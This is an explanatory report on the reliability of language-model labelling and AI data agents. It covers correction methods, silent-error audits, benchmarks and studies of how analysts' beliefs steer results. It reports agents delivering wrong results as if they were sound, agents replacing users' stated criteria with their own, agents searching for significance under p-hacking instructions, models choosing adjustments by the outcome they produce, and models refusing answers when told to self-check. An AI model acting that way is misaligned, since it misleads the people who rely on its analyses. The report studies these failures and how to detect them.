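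Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The texts already had human labels or objectively correct ones. Eighteen models relabelled them, using several wordings of the instructions for each task, and produced 13 million labels.

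The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the original labels and again with each set of machine labels, and counted the machine-based conclusion as wrong if it disagreed. The results for the best and worst models were:

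| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the original labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that the original labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Average error in the size of correctly detected differences | 41% | 77% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random labels would have scored 53%, so the small model did barely better than chance.

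Accurate labelling did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task, some configurations scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The wording of the instructions had little effect on average, but by choosing among the models and wordings in the study, a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences. This is the multiple comparisons problem again, except that the extra attempts happen before the statistical test and don't show up in it.

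Part of the 31% comes from how the study defines a mistake. If the original labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the machine's give 0.051, that counts as an error, though the two results are practically the same. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they stayed frequent far from it. The models are also old. GPT-4o was the strongest kind tested, and today's models probably do better. How much better is unclear, because the gains were already shrinking. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk of error for Llama models by only 5 percentage points.

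### Correcting the machine's total

An analyst can estimate the machine's error and subtract it. The method requires a person to label a random sample of the texts, preferably without seeing the machine's labels, since annotators in one trial left AI suggestions uncorrected. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the corrected rate is:

**mean of the machine labels over all texts + mean of (human label − machine label) over the sample**

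Suppose a model flags 6% of a million transcripts as containing cheating. A person labels a random sample of 500 and finds that the model made 15 false flags and 5 misses. False flags raise the model's rate and misses lower it, so the correction is (5 − 15) / 500, or −2 percentage points. The corrected rate is 6% − 2% = 4%.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the sample. The differences between human and machine labels have a standard deviation of about 0.199. Dividing this by the square root of 500 gives a standard error of 0.89 percentage points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the true rate is probably between 2.3% and 5.7%. Although the model agreed with the person on 96% of the sample, its uncorrected total was 50% higher than the corrected one.

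The sample has to include transcripts that the model did not flag. Suppose the model flagged 30 of the 500, the same 6% as in the whole collection. An analyst who checked only those 30 would find that half were false and cut the estimate to 3%, but would not learn that the model had missed 5 of the 20 real cases.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and extended it from averages to other quantities, including regression coefficients. Their confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, but they are narrower when the model is more accurate. If the model in the example had made only two false flags and two misses, the margin would have been about 0.8 points.

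The million machine labels in the original example did not make the estimate more precise, because the model made as many mistakes as there were real cases. The person found 20 real cases among the 500, which is also 4%, and the margin for an estimate based on those 500 alone is also 1.7 points.

The analyst can reduce the margin by giving the machine labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every machine label by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine labels. In the example, the best weight is close to 0.5. The first term becomes 3%, the second becomes +1%, and the total is still 4%, but the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points. Getting that margin from hand labels alone would take roughly 770 of them instead of 500. With a suitable weight,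 the variance is never greater than with hand labels alone.

In practice the benefit has been less reliable. Baumann and colleagues tried two more elaborate corrections on their hypotheses. Both greatly reduced false positives, and one brought them down to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But they also missed more real differences, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and machine labels were mixed without correction. With 1,000 human labels, discarding the machine's labels worked best on average, though about 20% of the conclusions were still wrong. A language model may not be worth using for an analyst who has one question and can get 1,000 careful human labels. It is more useful for finding examples, or when people can label only a few texts.

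Comparing groups takes more hand labels because the model's errors may differ from group to group. Correcting the Dungeons & Dragons flags, for example, would require hand-labeled conversations from gamers. Five hundred labels spread over 1,000 clusters average one for every two clusters, which is enough to correct the total but not the individual clusters.

When the answer to a question depends on a few records, checking those takes less work than checking at random. *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors* (Schreiber and Amsterdamer, 2026) describes a database with ten entries, each stating that the same person founded a different company. If a model labels all ten as correct, the person is a founder unless every label is wrong. If it labels all ten as incorrect, a single mistake overturns the conclusion that the person never founded a company. If each label has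 an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Schreiber and Amsterdamer's program traces how each label affects the answer and selects which ones to send to an expert or a better model. In their experiments, this made the answers highly reliable with much less work than rechecking everything.

### What hand labels cannot repair

The correction estimates how common a category is, so someone must have thought of the category first. If agents start to cheat in a new way that the instructions don't cover, both the model and the person may label those runs "no", in which case the corrected total will be precise but too low. Clustering without fixed categories can help, as can adding an "other" label with a required explanation, which Dubois and colleagues recommend. Neither guarantees that the new behaviour will form a group or that anyone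 will notice it.

The method also treats the human label as the truth, so it moves the estimate towards what the person would have said about every text, including their mistakes. For some behaviours, people may not agree on the right label. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, the speaker notes that people find it hard to agree on a definition of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Baumann and colleagues avoided this difficulty by removing texts on which the human annotators disagreed, but an analyst who did the same would have results only for the texts on which annotators agreed.

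A random sample can easily miss rare events, such as ten transcripts in a million that show an agent deleting evidence. If a sample of 500 contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, or some 6,000 cases in the million. Clustering with Clio doesn't solve this, because Clio finds patterns that recur across many conversations and, as its designers state, can't prove that a behaviour is absent. A targeted search by a language model might find one of the ten, but analysts can't estimate how many it missed without testing it on a known set of real cases.

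## How AI agents analyse data and make errors that raise no alarm

A labelling model makes the same kind of judgement a million times, so a person can check 500 of those judgements and estimate how many of the rest are wrong. A data agent reaches a single answer through dozens of different decisions, most of them made only once. Someone has to find out what those decisions were to know whether the answer is right.

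### The agent's loop and its unstated choices

In *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues divide a data agent's work into perception, planning, execution, verification and repair. The agent moves back and forth between these stages as results come in. It reads the request, finds the files, infers what the columns mean, writes and runs code, inspects the output, revises and reports. At each step it has to decide something the user didn't specify.

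Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give the example of a business analyst who asks an agent which region earned the most per active customer last quarter, leaving out trial accounts. The request is ambiguous, though it looks precise. The company's fiscal quarter may differ from the calendar quarter, and "active" could cover everyone with an open account or only those who bought something. The agent picks a meaning for each phrase as it reads.

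The agent then looks for the data, and company databases often hold several versions of the same table. *SynthCorp*, by Zhang, Garg and colleagues at Google (2026), simulates companies with this problem. One is a coffee shop that starts recording customers' milk choices on its third day and keeps a frozen copy of the old sales table. An agent that opens the copy finds real sales in a sensible format, but none from after the change. In some of the simulated companies, up to 68% of the tasks involved a correct table stored alongside backups, snapshots or other copies.

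Column names rarely make clear what the values mean. In the coffee shop, a blank under milk choice before the third day means that nobody recorded the choice, not that the customer took no milk. In the question about regions, the agent has to decide whether a column called "region" refers to the customer or to the sales office. A status code of 4 can mean a cancelled order, but an agent has to find the glossary to learn this. Zhang and colleagues found that giving models a single relevant document raised their accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, and that letting them search over several steps added another 12 to 20.

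Writing the code brings choices that a business user may not know exist. To calculate revenue per active customer, the agent joins a table of customers to a table of purchases. The most common kind of join keeps only the customers who appear in both tables, so it drops active customers who bought nothing. Suppose the figures are as follows:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Active customers | 100 | 100 |
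| Active customers who bought something | 40 | 80 |
| Revenue | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Revenue per active customer | $80 | $120 |
| Revenue per customer left after the join | $200 | $150 |

If "active" means an open account, the answer is South. After the join, the agent answers North.

A database returns an error message if a column doesn't exist, but not if the denominator is wrong. The data can also arrive damaged. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports tests in which data services failed without returning an error. Three frontier models gave a wrong count in 59% to 89% of the runs with such a fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst.

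The agent next inspects the output and decides how much checking is enough. Two region names with plausible dollar amounts give it little reason to look further. If something did go wrong, it has to choose which step to revise, and Zhou and colleagues note that an error message often shows only a late symptom of an earlier mistake. Suppose the code fails because the customer table has no region column. Substituting the sales office's region removes the error message, but the analysis then answers a different question.

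Finally, the agent decides how firmly to state its conclusion. In *NIBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judged whether brain-imaging data supported scientific claims, contradicted them or left them open. Each model was right 73.1% of the time and made 29 mistakes. But Opus 5.5 was too certain in 18 of its mistakes, whereas GPT-6 Astra was too cautious in 22 of its own. A user who knew only the accuracy figure could not tell which model was more likely to overstate a finding.

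*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) studies agents that go ahead with a step the data do not justify. Experts checked the final reports from 32 such failures. In 17 of them, the agent asserted a conclusion or recommended an action that the data ruled out. In the other 15, it left out the invalid figure or found an acceptable substitute, so the bad intermediate result did not reach the reader.

### How well agents do in late 2026

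Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 measure how often agents get all of this right. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 344 tasks from 15 fields, including 102 from real work at the financial technology company Ant Group. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests agents doing data science on an ordinary desktop computer, using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce 138 result files from the raw data and methods of 20 published biology studies. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) splits 97 biology analyses into 662 steps and assigns them one at a time, as a scientist might in a long conversation. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a New York food delivery company with 81 million orders.

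| Benchmark | Researchers | Best system tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticDataBench | Sun and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5 in Codex | average score of 48.8% |
| DSAgentBench | Rahman and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7% of tasks |
| BixBench3 | Koch and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% of the requested files |
| OmicsBench | Shaked and Nagisetty | Claude Opus 5 | average score of 57% |
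| Argo-Bench | Tomitsuka and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% of tasks, average score of 59.5% |

The first two results understate what current agents can do. For AgenticDataBench, Sun and colleagues tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5, all of which had stronger successors by the autumn. The score also depends on the harness, the program that runs the model's code and returns the output to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.6% in Claude Code, its maker's harness, but 31.6% in Codex, where it often stopped early. The best-scoring combination of model and harness finished 99.7% of its tasks but had an average score below 50%, so finishing a task was almost no evidence that the answer was right.

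In DSAgentBench, agents had to navigate a screen as well as analyse data, and they had only 15 actions to do both, though GPT-4o gained little from having 50. Three people with data science experience completed 85.1% of the same tasks. Data agents normally write and run code directly, so the 28-point gap between people and agents partly reflects trouble with windows and menus.

BixBench3 and OmicsBench tested newer models. Koch and colleagues counted a file as correct if it matched the published one closely enough to keep its main biological meaning. Average scores fell from 37% on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data to 10% on those with more than 100. Claude Opus 5 scored only 41%, partly because it put some files in the wrong format, an error that a user would notice at once. In OmicsBench, every model did worse on steps that built on its earlier answers. The best score rose to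 67% when agents could retry answers marked wrong, but a scientist with a new question has no answer key to mark them with.

Argo-Bench tested the strongest models of the five. Its agents work with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows and act on their findings, for example by banning accounts they classify as fraudulent. A grader then calculates the effects in the simulation, which for bans are the fraud losses prevented minus the revenue lost from honest customers. Tomitsuka and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent scored at least 95 out of 100. They found models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective.

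One of their tasks is to make a forecast for May that depends on a minimum-pay rule for couriers. The reference solution works out the rule from six of the tables and scores 94. Repeating April's figure of $1.44 million would look reasonable, but that forecast would be off by $1.41 million and score −1.

Agents do far better on other tests. The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a test of turning questions into database queries, rose from 23.8% when the test was released to 96.7% by September 2026. In SynthCorp, leading agents matched the reference answers in up to 94% of runs once the researchers allowed for differences in format, though all the agents made mistakes on harder questions that combined several business events. Agents can now mostly handle well-defined questions about one event, but not open-ended work across a large company database.

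The answer keys may also be wrong. Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow's published reference queries and 52.8% of those in another test, BIRD Mini-Dev. They avoided the problem by simulating the company, so they knew the exact answers. They also kept outdated and conflicting tables out of its database, because with them the right answer would have depended on undocumented conventions. Consultants who work with such databases called the absence of these tables the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Results on a real company's data could therefore be worse, unless its staff tell the agent which tables to use.

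### Silent errors

A silent error is a wrong result that an agent delivers as if it were normal, with no crash or warning. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how common these errors are in DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results. They ran it on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks and examined the 580 runs that scored zero. DS-STAR made a silent error in 405 of these runs (69.8%) and delivered no result in another 84.

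The 69.8% covers only failures, but a user would care more about the share of delivered results that are wrong. Of the 970 results DS-STAR delivered, 405 (41.8%) were silent errors. This is probably an undercount, because the audit left out runs that earned partial credit. But the audit also relied on the benchmarks' answer keys, so a few of the "errors" may have been correct.

In one case, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side in a table of five rows, each pairing the entries with the same rank. The agent merged the rankings without specifying which rows belonged together, so the computer paired every entry in one with every entry in the other and produced 25 rows. The table still had the right column names and real values in every cell. The average of either column would even have been correct, because each value appeared five times, but a total would have been five times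 too large.

Yan and colleagues sorted the silent errors into five types. In a scope or selection error, the agent uses the wrong records, for example by including trial accounts. In a transformation error, it damages the data while combining or reshaping them, as in the 25-row table. In a calculation error, it applies the wrong formula, such as a total where the user wanted an average. In an output error, the agent returns the wrong output, such as a dollar amount when the user asked for a region. The fifth type is data that the agent made up or could not support.

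Dutta and Moharir also describe errors that an audit of wrong answers cannot find, because the answer is right but the computation behind it is wrong. An agent that fails to exclude trial accounts may name the right region this quarter but the wrong one next quarter, when a promotion brings in thousands of trial users. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev. When it wrote queries directly, it answered 20 correctly, but 11 of those answers came from queries that failed their checks. Some of those 11 queries may have been sound, because the checks compared each query with the benchmark's reference query, and the audit found errors in about half of the reference queries.

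### Checks that run during the analysis

Yan and colleagues' remedy is RADAR, a system that sits between the language model and the data. It is designed to expose silent errors while the agent can still fix them.

Before the analysis starts, RADAR profiles every file and notes how much of it the profile covers. It then selects the sources that seem relevant to the question and shows extracts from them, with their locations, to the model. RADAR therefore informs the model when it has seen, for example, only ten rows of a table.

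The agent uses eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table, listing a column's values, running a query or submitting an answer. Each has named inputs and settings, so the system can record the agent's request and the result. Before running a query, the system checks it against these records for conflicts.

Suppose the agent wants the rows in which the country is "United States", but the table uses "USA". An ordinary database would return no rows, and the agent might report a total of zero. RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the values that do occur, but only if it has a complete list of them. The list is complete when

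**0 < d ≤ τ, and the list contains exactly d different values,**

where d is the number of distinct values in the column, ignoring blanks, and τ is the largest number that the system will list. If the agent has seen only a preview with "USA" and "Canada" in it, the query goes ahead, because "United States" might appear further down. This rule keeps the system from blocking correct work on a guess.

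Other checks test for column names that don't exist and merges without a matching key. On the task with two rankings, RADAR blocked the merge before it ran and required either a matching key or a statement that every combination was intended. The agent then paired the entries by rank.

Some results, such as a filtered query that returns no rows, are suspicious but not clearly wrong. In that case, RADAR gives the agent information about the values and matching keys, and the agent decides whether to accept the empty result. The system can also repair code that crashes, but it rejects any repair that uses different source data. This rule blocks some fixes that remove an error message by changing the question being answered, but it does not block a switch to another column in the same table.

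With the same language model in both systems, the results on the 1,054 tasks were:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Silent errors, as a share of deliveries | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, as a share of deliveries | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, as a share of deliveries | 17.6% | 15.6% |

On KramaBench, one of the three benchmarks, RADAR took 89 seconds per task, compared with 307 for DS-STAR, and cost a third as much. It scored 0.723, close to the 0.768 that human experts achieved in an earlier study.

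The checks account for only part of the gain. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, feedback and repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they kept the checks but removed the early look at the data, the count rose to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR's. Showing the model the right evidence at the start therefore prevented at least as many silent errors as the checks, feedback and repairs did.

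All the silent-error counts come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RADAR also had the best KramaBench score with GPT-5.6 Luna (0.738, against 0.610 for the best rival) and with the much older GPT-4.1-mini, so its accuracy advantage does not depend on one model. It is unknown whether RADAR prevents as many silent errors in a stronger model, which might make fewer of the mechanical mistakes that RADAR catches best.

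### Why wrong scope is harder to catch

Converted to counts, transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, while errors of scope or selection fell only from about 171 to 161. Scope and selection errors made up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

Software can test whether a step fits the data much more easily than whether it fits what the user meant. It can flag a merge without a matching key, which is suspicious whatever the user wanted. But a query that includes trial accounts is consistent with the data, because trial accounts are real records with valid values. A filter for "USA" passes every check even if the user asked about North America. To find such mistakes, a program would have to compare the code with the meaning of the request, and RADAR deliberately leaves that to the language model that made the mistake.

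*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* shows how well an automatic guard can work when it checks invariants, which are relations that must hold whatever the user is trying to find out. The guard cut the frontier models' wrong counts to between 0% and 1.4% of faulty runs, and accuracy on runs without faults was 98.1%. Telling the models to do the check themselves also reduced wrong answers, to 4.5%, but their accuracy on runs without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

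Checks of this kind need someone to think of the right relation. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports a similar problem outside data analysis, with agents that built computer models of factories. The agents made 30 silent errors in 243 attempts. The basic test, whether a model could be built and run, caught four of the 45 defects that the researchers planted in correct models. Eight checks on how the simulated factory behaved flagged 16 of the agents' 30 errors. Half of the 30 were the same mistake, which counted a worker on a break as busy, and both language models tested made it. Comparing two agents' answers would therefore have missed some of these errors, because both agents could have been wrong in the same way.

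Another approach is to make the agent record its plan in a form that a program can check. Dutta and Moharir propose an execution contract, a short structured record of the tables, filters, matching key, grouping and formula that the agent plans to use. A program can then confirm, for example, that the query excludes trial accounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 24 of the 100 questions correctly with contracts and 20 without, but 11 of those 24 answers came from queries that failed the checks. These differences are too small to show that contracts help. Their sample contract for the question about regions also includes the matching key but not the type of join, so the checks would miss the mistake that turned South into North.

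A contract is most useful when the user has stated the criterion, but agents often ignore even stated criteria. Shaked and Nagisetty had a language model describe failed attempts in OmicsBench and then grouped the descriptions. In one common kind of failure, agents replaced the criterion in the instructions with their own, for instance by testing a list of genes they had written themselves instead of the whole data set. For nearly all the models, this kind made up 22% to 34% of the failures that fitted into a group, although most failures did not fit into any. No person checked the language model's descriptions. A program could catch some of these failures by comparing the code with the written instruction.

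It could not do so for choices the user never stated. The obvious remedy is to ask the user, and Zhou and colleagues list the lack of clarification among the main unsolved problems of data agents. Benchmarks do little to encourage asking. Under the OmicsBench instructions, agents must pick the most reasonable interpretation and not ask for clarification, which makes grading easier but rewards guessing.

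A single analysis can involve dozens of choices, so it would be impractical for an agent to ask the user about all of them. It could ask only about choices that change the answer. For example, it could calculate revenue per customer for both the fiscal and the calendar quarter, and ask only if the region with the highest figure differs. The user may then find that both versions are defensible.

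## Why sound analyses of the same data disagree

An analysis path is a complete set of choices about data, measures, model and reporting that leads to a result. In the question about revenue per active customer, for example, each combination of definitions of "last quarter" and "active" belongs to a different path. Seven choices with three defensible options each give 3⁷, or 2,187, paths, and the reader usually sees the result of only one.

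The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths" in 2013. They argued, as Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) explain in *ForkSCOPE*, that a p-value can be invalid even when the analyst runs only one test, because the analyst chose that test after seeing the data. Suppose a health analyst notices that admissions rose mostly among people over 70 and tests only that group. Correcting for multiple comparisons changes nothing, because there was only one test. But if the rise had been among children, the analyst would have tested children instead, so chance had several ways to produce a finding.

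### Twenty-nine teams and one data set

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018) whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams received the same data on 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and on the referees those players had met during their careers. Two people had rated the skin tone of 1,586 of the players from photographs.

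The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median result, 1.31, means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The results ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, though the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

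The teams had to decide how to allow for strict referees, whether to adjust for a player's position, and how to handle players without a rating. They used 21 different combinations of adjustment variables. Some of these choices have no clearly right answer. For instance, the records listed the league each player was in when the data were compiled, which was not always his league when he received a card. Adjusting for league therefore uses partly wrong information, but leaving it out ignores real differences between leagues.

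The question was also ambiguous. It could be about the raw difference in red cards, which needs no adjustment, or about how referees treat players who are alike in everything but skin tone, which needs a lot of adjustment. Teams that read it differently should get different numbers. A more precise question would probably have narrowed the range of results but left some disagreement. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and their ratings of the quality of one another's work did not explain much of the disagreement.

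In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people independently reanalyse the data for each claim. While 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin, 74% reached the same conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. This suggests that human analysts rarely contradict each other outright, but a second analyst will often find the evidence weaker than the first did.

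### Agents with the same instructions

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested whether copies of the same AI model agree with each other. They gave six models records of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to combine the files, identify people who had been reappointed, and estimate how the reappointment rate varied with the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, instructions and settings ten times, for 480 attempts in all.

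Models given identical instructions and settings still produced different estimates, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes their output least random. Most attempts found no significant relationship, but the slopes varied in size and direction, and a few attempts would have supported a significant finding. The differences began in data preparation, where the code sorted tied records differently or kept different rows with missing values. The models wrote their code without seeing its output. An agent that can inspect its results might correct some of these differences, but not those where both options are reasonable.

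Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave a much larger task to 150 agents that could inspect their results. The agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, tested six hypotheses about trading in a large stock-market fund between 2015 and 2024, using about 7 billion rows of data. On the trend in trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, whereas those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be right, because fewer shares can change hands for more money when the price rises. This choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' answers.

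The agents' choices differed by model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one family of measures and all the Opus agents chose another. Running one model many times therefore understates the range of reasonable results. Using both models would still understate it somewhat. In the human study on which Gao and Xiao based theirs, 58% of the teams calculated relative changes, but none of the 150 agents did. The wording of the instructions may have steered the agents away from this method.

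Gao and Xiao then gave every agent a written review by another AI. Afterwards 42% of the agents changed a measure, but they switched in opposite directions and the spread hardly changed. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80% to 99% among those that converged on the same family of measures. Much of this was imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they found the best method.

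### How beliefs steer an analysis

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested whether instructions could push agents towards a conclusion. They used data from the referee study, an experiment on programmers who work with AI, and a long-running survey of American voters. They fixed the quantity that the agents had to estimate, removing the ambiguity the referee teams had faced. Four models each worked under five personas, or descriptions of the analyst's attitude. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The fourth told the agent to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

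An AI auditor read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). Depending on the data set, support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the p-hacking persona than under the sceptical one. The instructions to search for support caused most of this gap. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. The audit reduced the gap between the personas but did not eliminate it.

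Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents different beliefs can be enough to make their analyses of the same data disagree. They gave agents four research questions, including whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and varied only a short paragraph about what the agent believed. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models for its report. Twenty agents worked under each belief.

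An earlier study had human teams analyse the immigration data and recorded their views. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The opposed agents differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes, but the two groups of agents still differed by 0.008.

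One likely reason beliefs mattered more in Miao and colleagues' study than in Bertran and colleagues' is the long search. The gap between agents with opposed beliefs was near zero in the first round and widened as they tried more models. The outcomes also differed, as Miao and colleagues compared effect sizes while Bertran and colleagues counted yes-or-no verdicts.

Miao and colleagues split the gap into exploration, which develops because agents with different beliefs try different analyses, and selection, which is added when each agent picks one result to report. If the two groups' average results differ by 0.001 in the first round and 0.011 in the tenth, and their final reports differ by 0.020, exploration accounts for 0.010 of the gap and selection for 0.009. Both contributed substantially on all four real questions.

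In the immigration data, analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, while those that used new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds of using arrivals were about twice as high for a pro-immigration agent as for an anti-immigration agent. Either measure would look reasonable in a finished report.

These agents had been assigned their beliefs, but ordinary agents bring their own. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, first measured what four models believed and then gave them identical data under different labels, in 1,800 runs with no persona. One task used 20,000 artificial health records in which an exposure really did raise the risk of throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol, as COVID-19 vaccination or simply as X. Adjusting for clinic visits and medication that came after the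 exposure hid some of the harm, so it was the wrong choice. The models chose it as their preferred analysis in the following shares of runs:

| Model | Exposure labelled alcohol | Exposure labelled vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% |

Alcohol and vaccines might call for different adjustments, so Yang built a second version in which the exposure had no effect and the same wrong adjustment created a false harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 now sometimes chose that adjustment for alcohol (12% and 20% of runs) but never for vaccination. Their choice followed the result the adjustment produced, which is hard to justify on medical grounds.

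Clearer instructions reduced the label's effect on GLM-5.2. With the vaccination label, it found harm in 12% of runs under the first version of the instructions. This rose to 28% when Yang specified the effect to estimate, and to 46% when the instructions also made clear which measurements came after the exposure. With the alcohol label, it found harm in 100% of runs under every version. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no conclusions hardly depended on the label in two of the three subject areas Yang tested, so a strong belief need not determine an agent's analysis.

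### The m-value

A p-value treats the analysis as fixed and concerns how the result might vary with new data. The m-value, which Miao and colleagues propose, treats the data as fixed and concerns how the result might vary with a different analysis. It is the probability that a reasonable analysis path would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. (The "m" is for "multiverse". A multiverse analysis runs many defensible paths on the same data and reports the spread of results.) For a reported result t, the two-sided version is:

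**m = 2 × the smaller of two shares: paths with results of t or less, and paths with results of t or more**

Suppose an analyst reports a positive effect, and 6 of 200 logged paths give an effect at least as large. If the analyst had predicted a positive effect in advance, the one-sided m-value is 6/200, or 0.03. If a negative effect would also have counted as a finding, the two-sided m-value is 0.06.

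Miao and colleagues estimate m with a method called Agentic Bootstrap, which resamples the analyses rather than the data, as the ordinary bootstrap does, to see how much a result varies. A language model writes personas for and against the claim, plus a neutral one. Agents with these personas analyse the data many times and log every model they fit, including those they don't report. AI reviewers repair or discard faulty analyses, and the method then compares the reported result with the distribution of the remaining results.

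For the immigration question, 60 agents produced over 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 of them passed. The middle 95% of these ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Measured in effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. A reader who looked at only one confidence interval would have seriously underestimated the uncertainty.

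The researchers then compared 897 analyses by the human teams with this distribution. One had a z-statistic of −12.2, which makes its p-value practically zero, but its m-value was 0.03. Of the human analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

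Some human results may also look extreme because the agents' range was too narrow, since about 20% of the human analyses used kinds of statistical model that the agents never tried. The 897 analyses came from only 42 teams, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the extreme results.

### Who decides which paths count

An m-value depends on which paths are in the comparison, even when the claim and the data stay the same. In the example with 200 paths, suppose a strict reviewer rejects 80 of the 194 less extreme ones. The one-sided m-value rises from 6/200 to 6/120, or from 0.03 to 0.05. Suppose instead that the agents overlooked a method that human experts often use, and including it adds 50 paths to the original 200. If 20 of the new paths are at least as extreme as the reported result, the m-value becomes 26/250, or about 0.10.

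Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer decide which analyses were reasonable. They also shaped the mix of analyses by running 20 agents for each of the three personas and telling every agent to vary seven kinds of choice. Nobody knows whether real analysts divide up this way. When the researchers rebuilt the distribution with a different company's model, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. That is reassuring about the choice of model, but two models can overlook the same methods. The m-value is therefore better evidence that a result is unusual among the analyses AI agents tend to run than among all the analyses experts would accept.

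Instead of sampling, Gao and Xiao have one agent list the choices that a published study could have made differently, and another rate each option as valid, questionable or invalid before any results exist. A third agent runs combinations selected from this list, and a fourth checks the code. Options are therefore included because they are defensible, rather than because agents pick them often.

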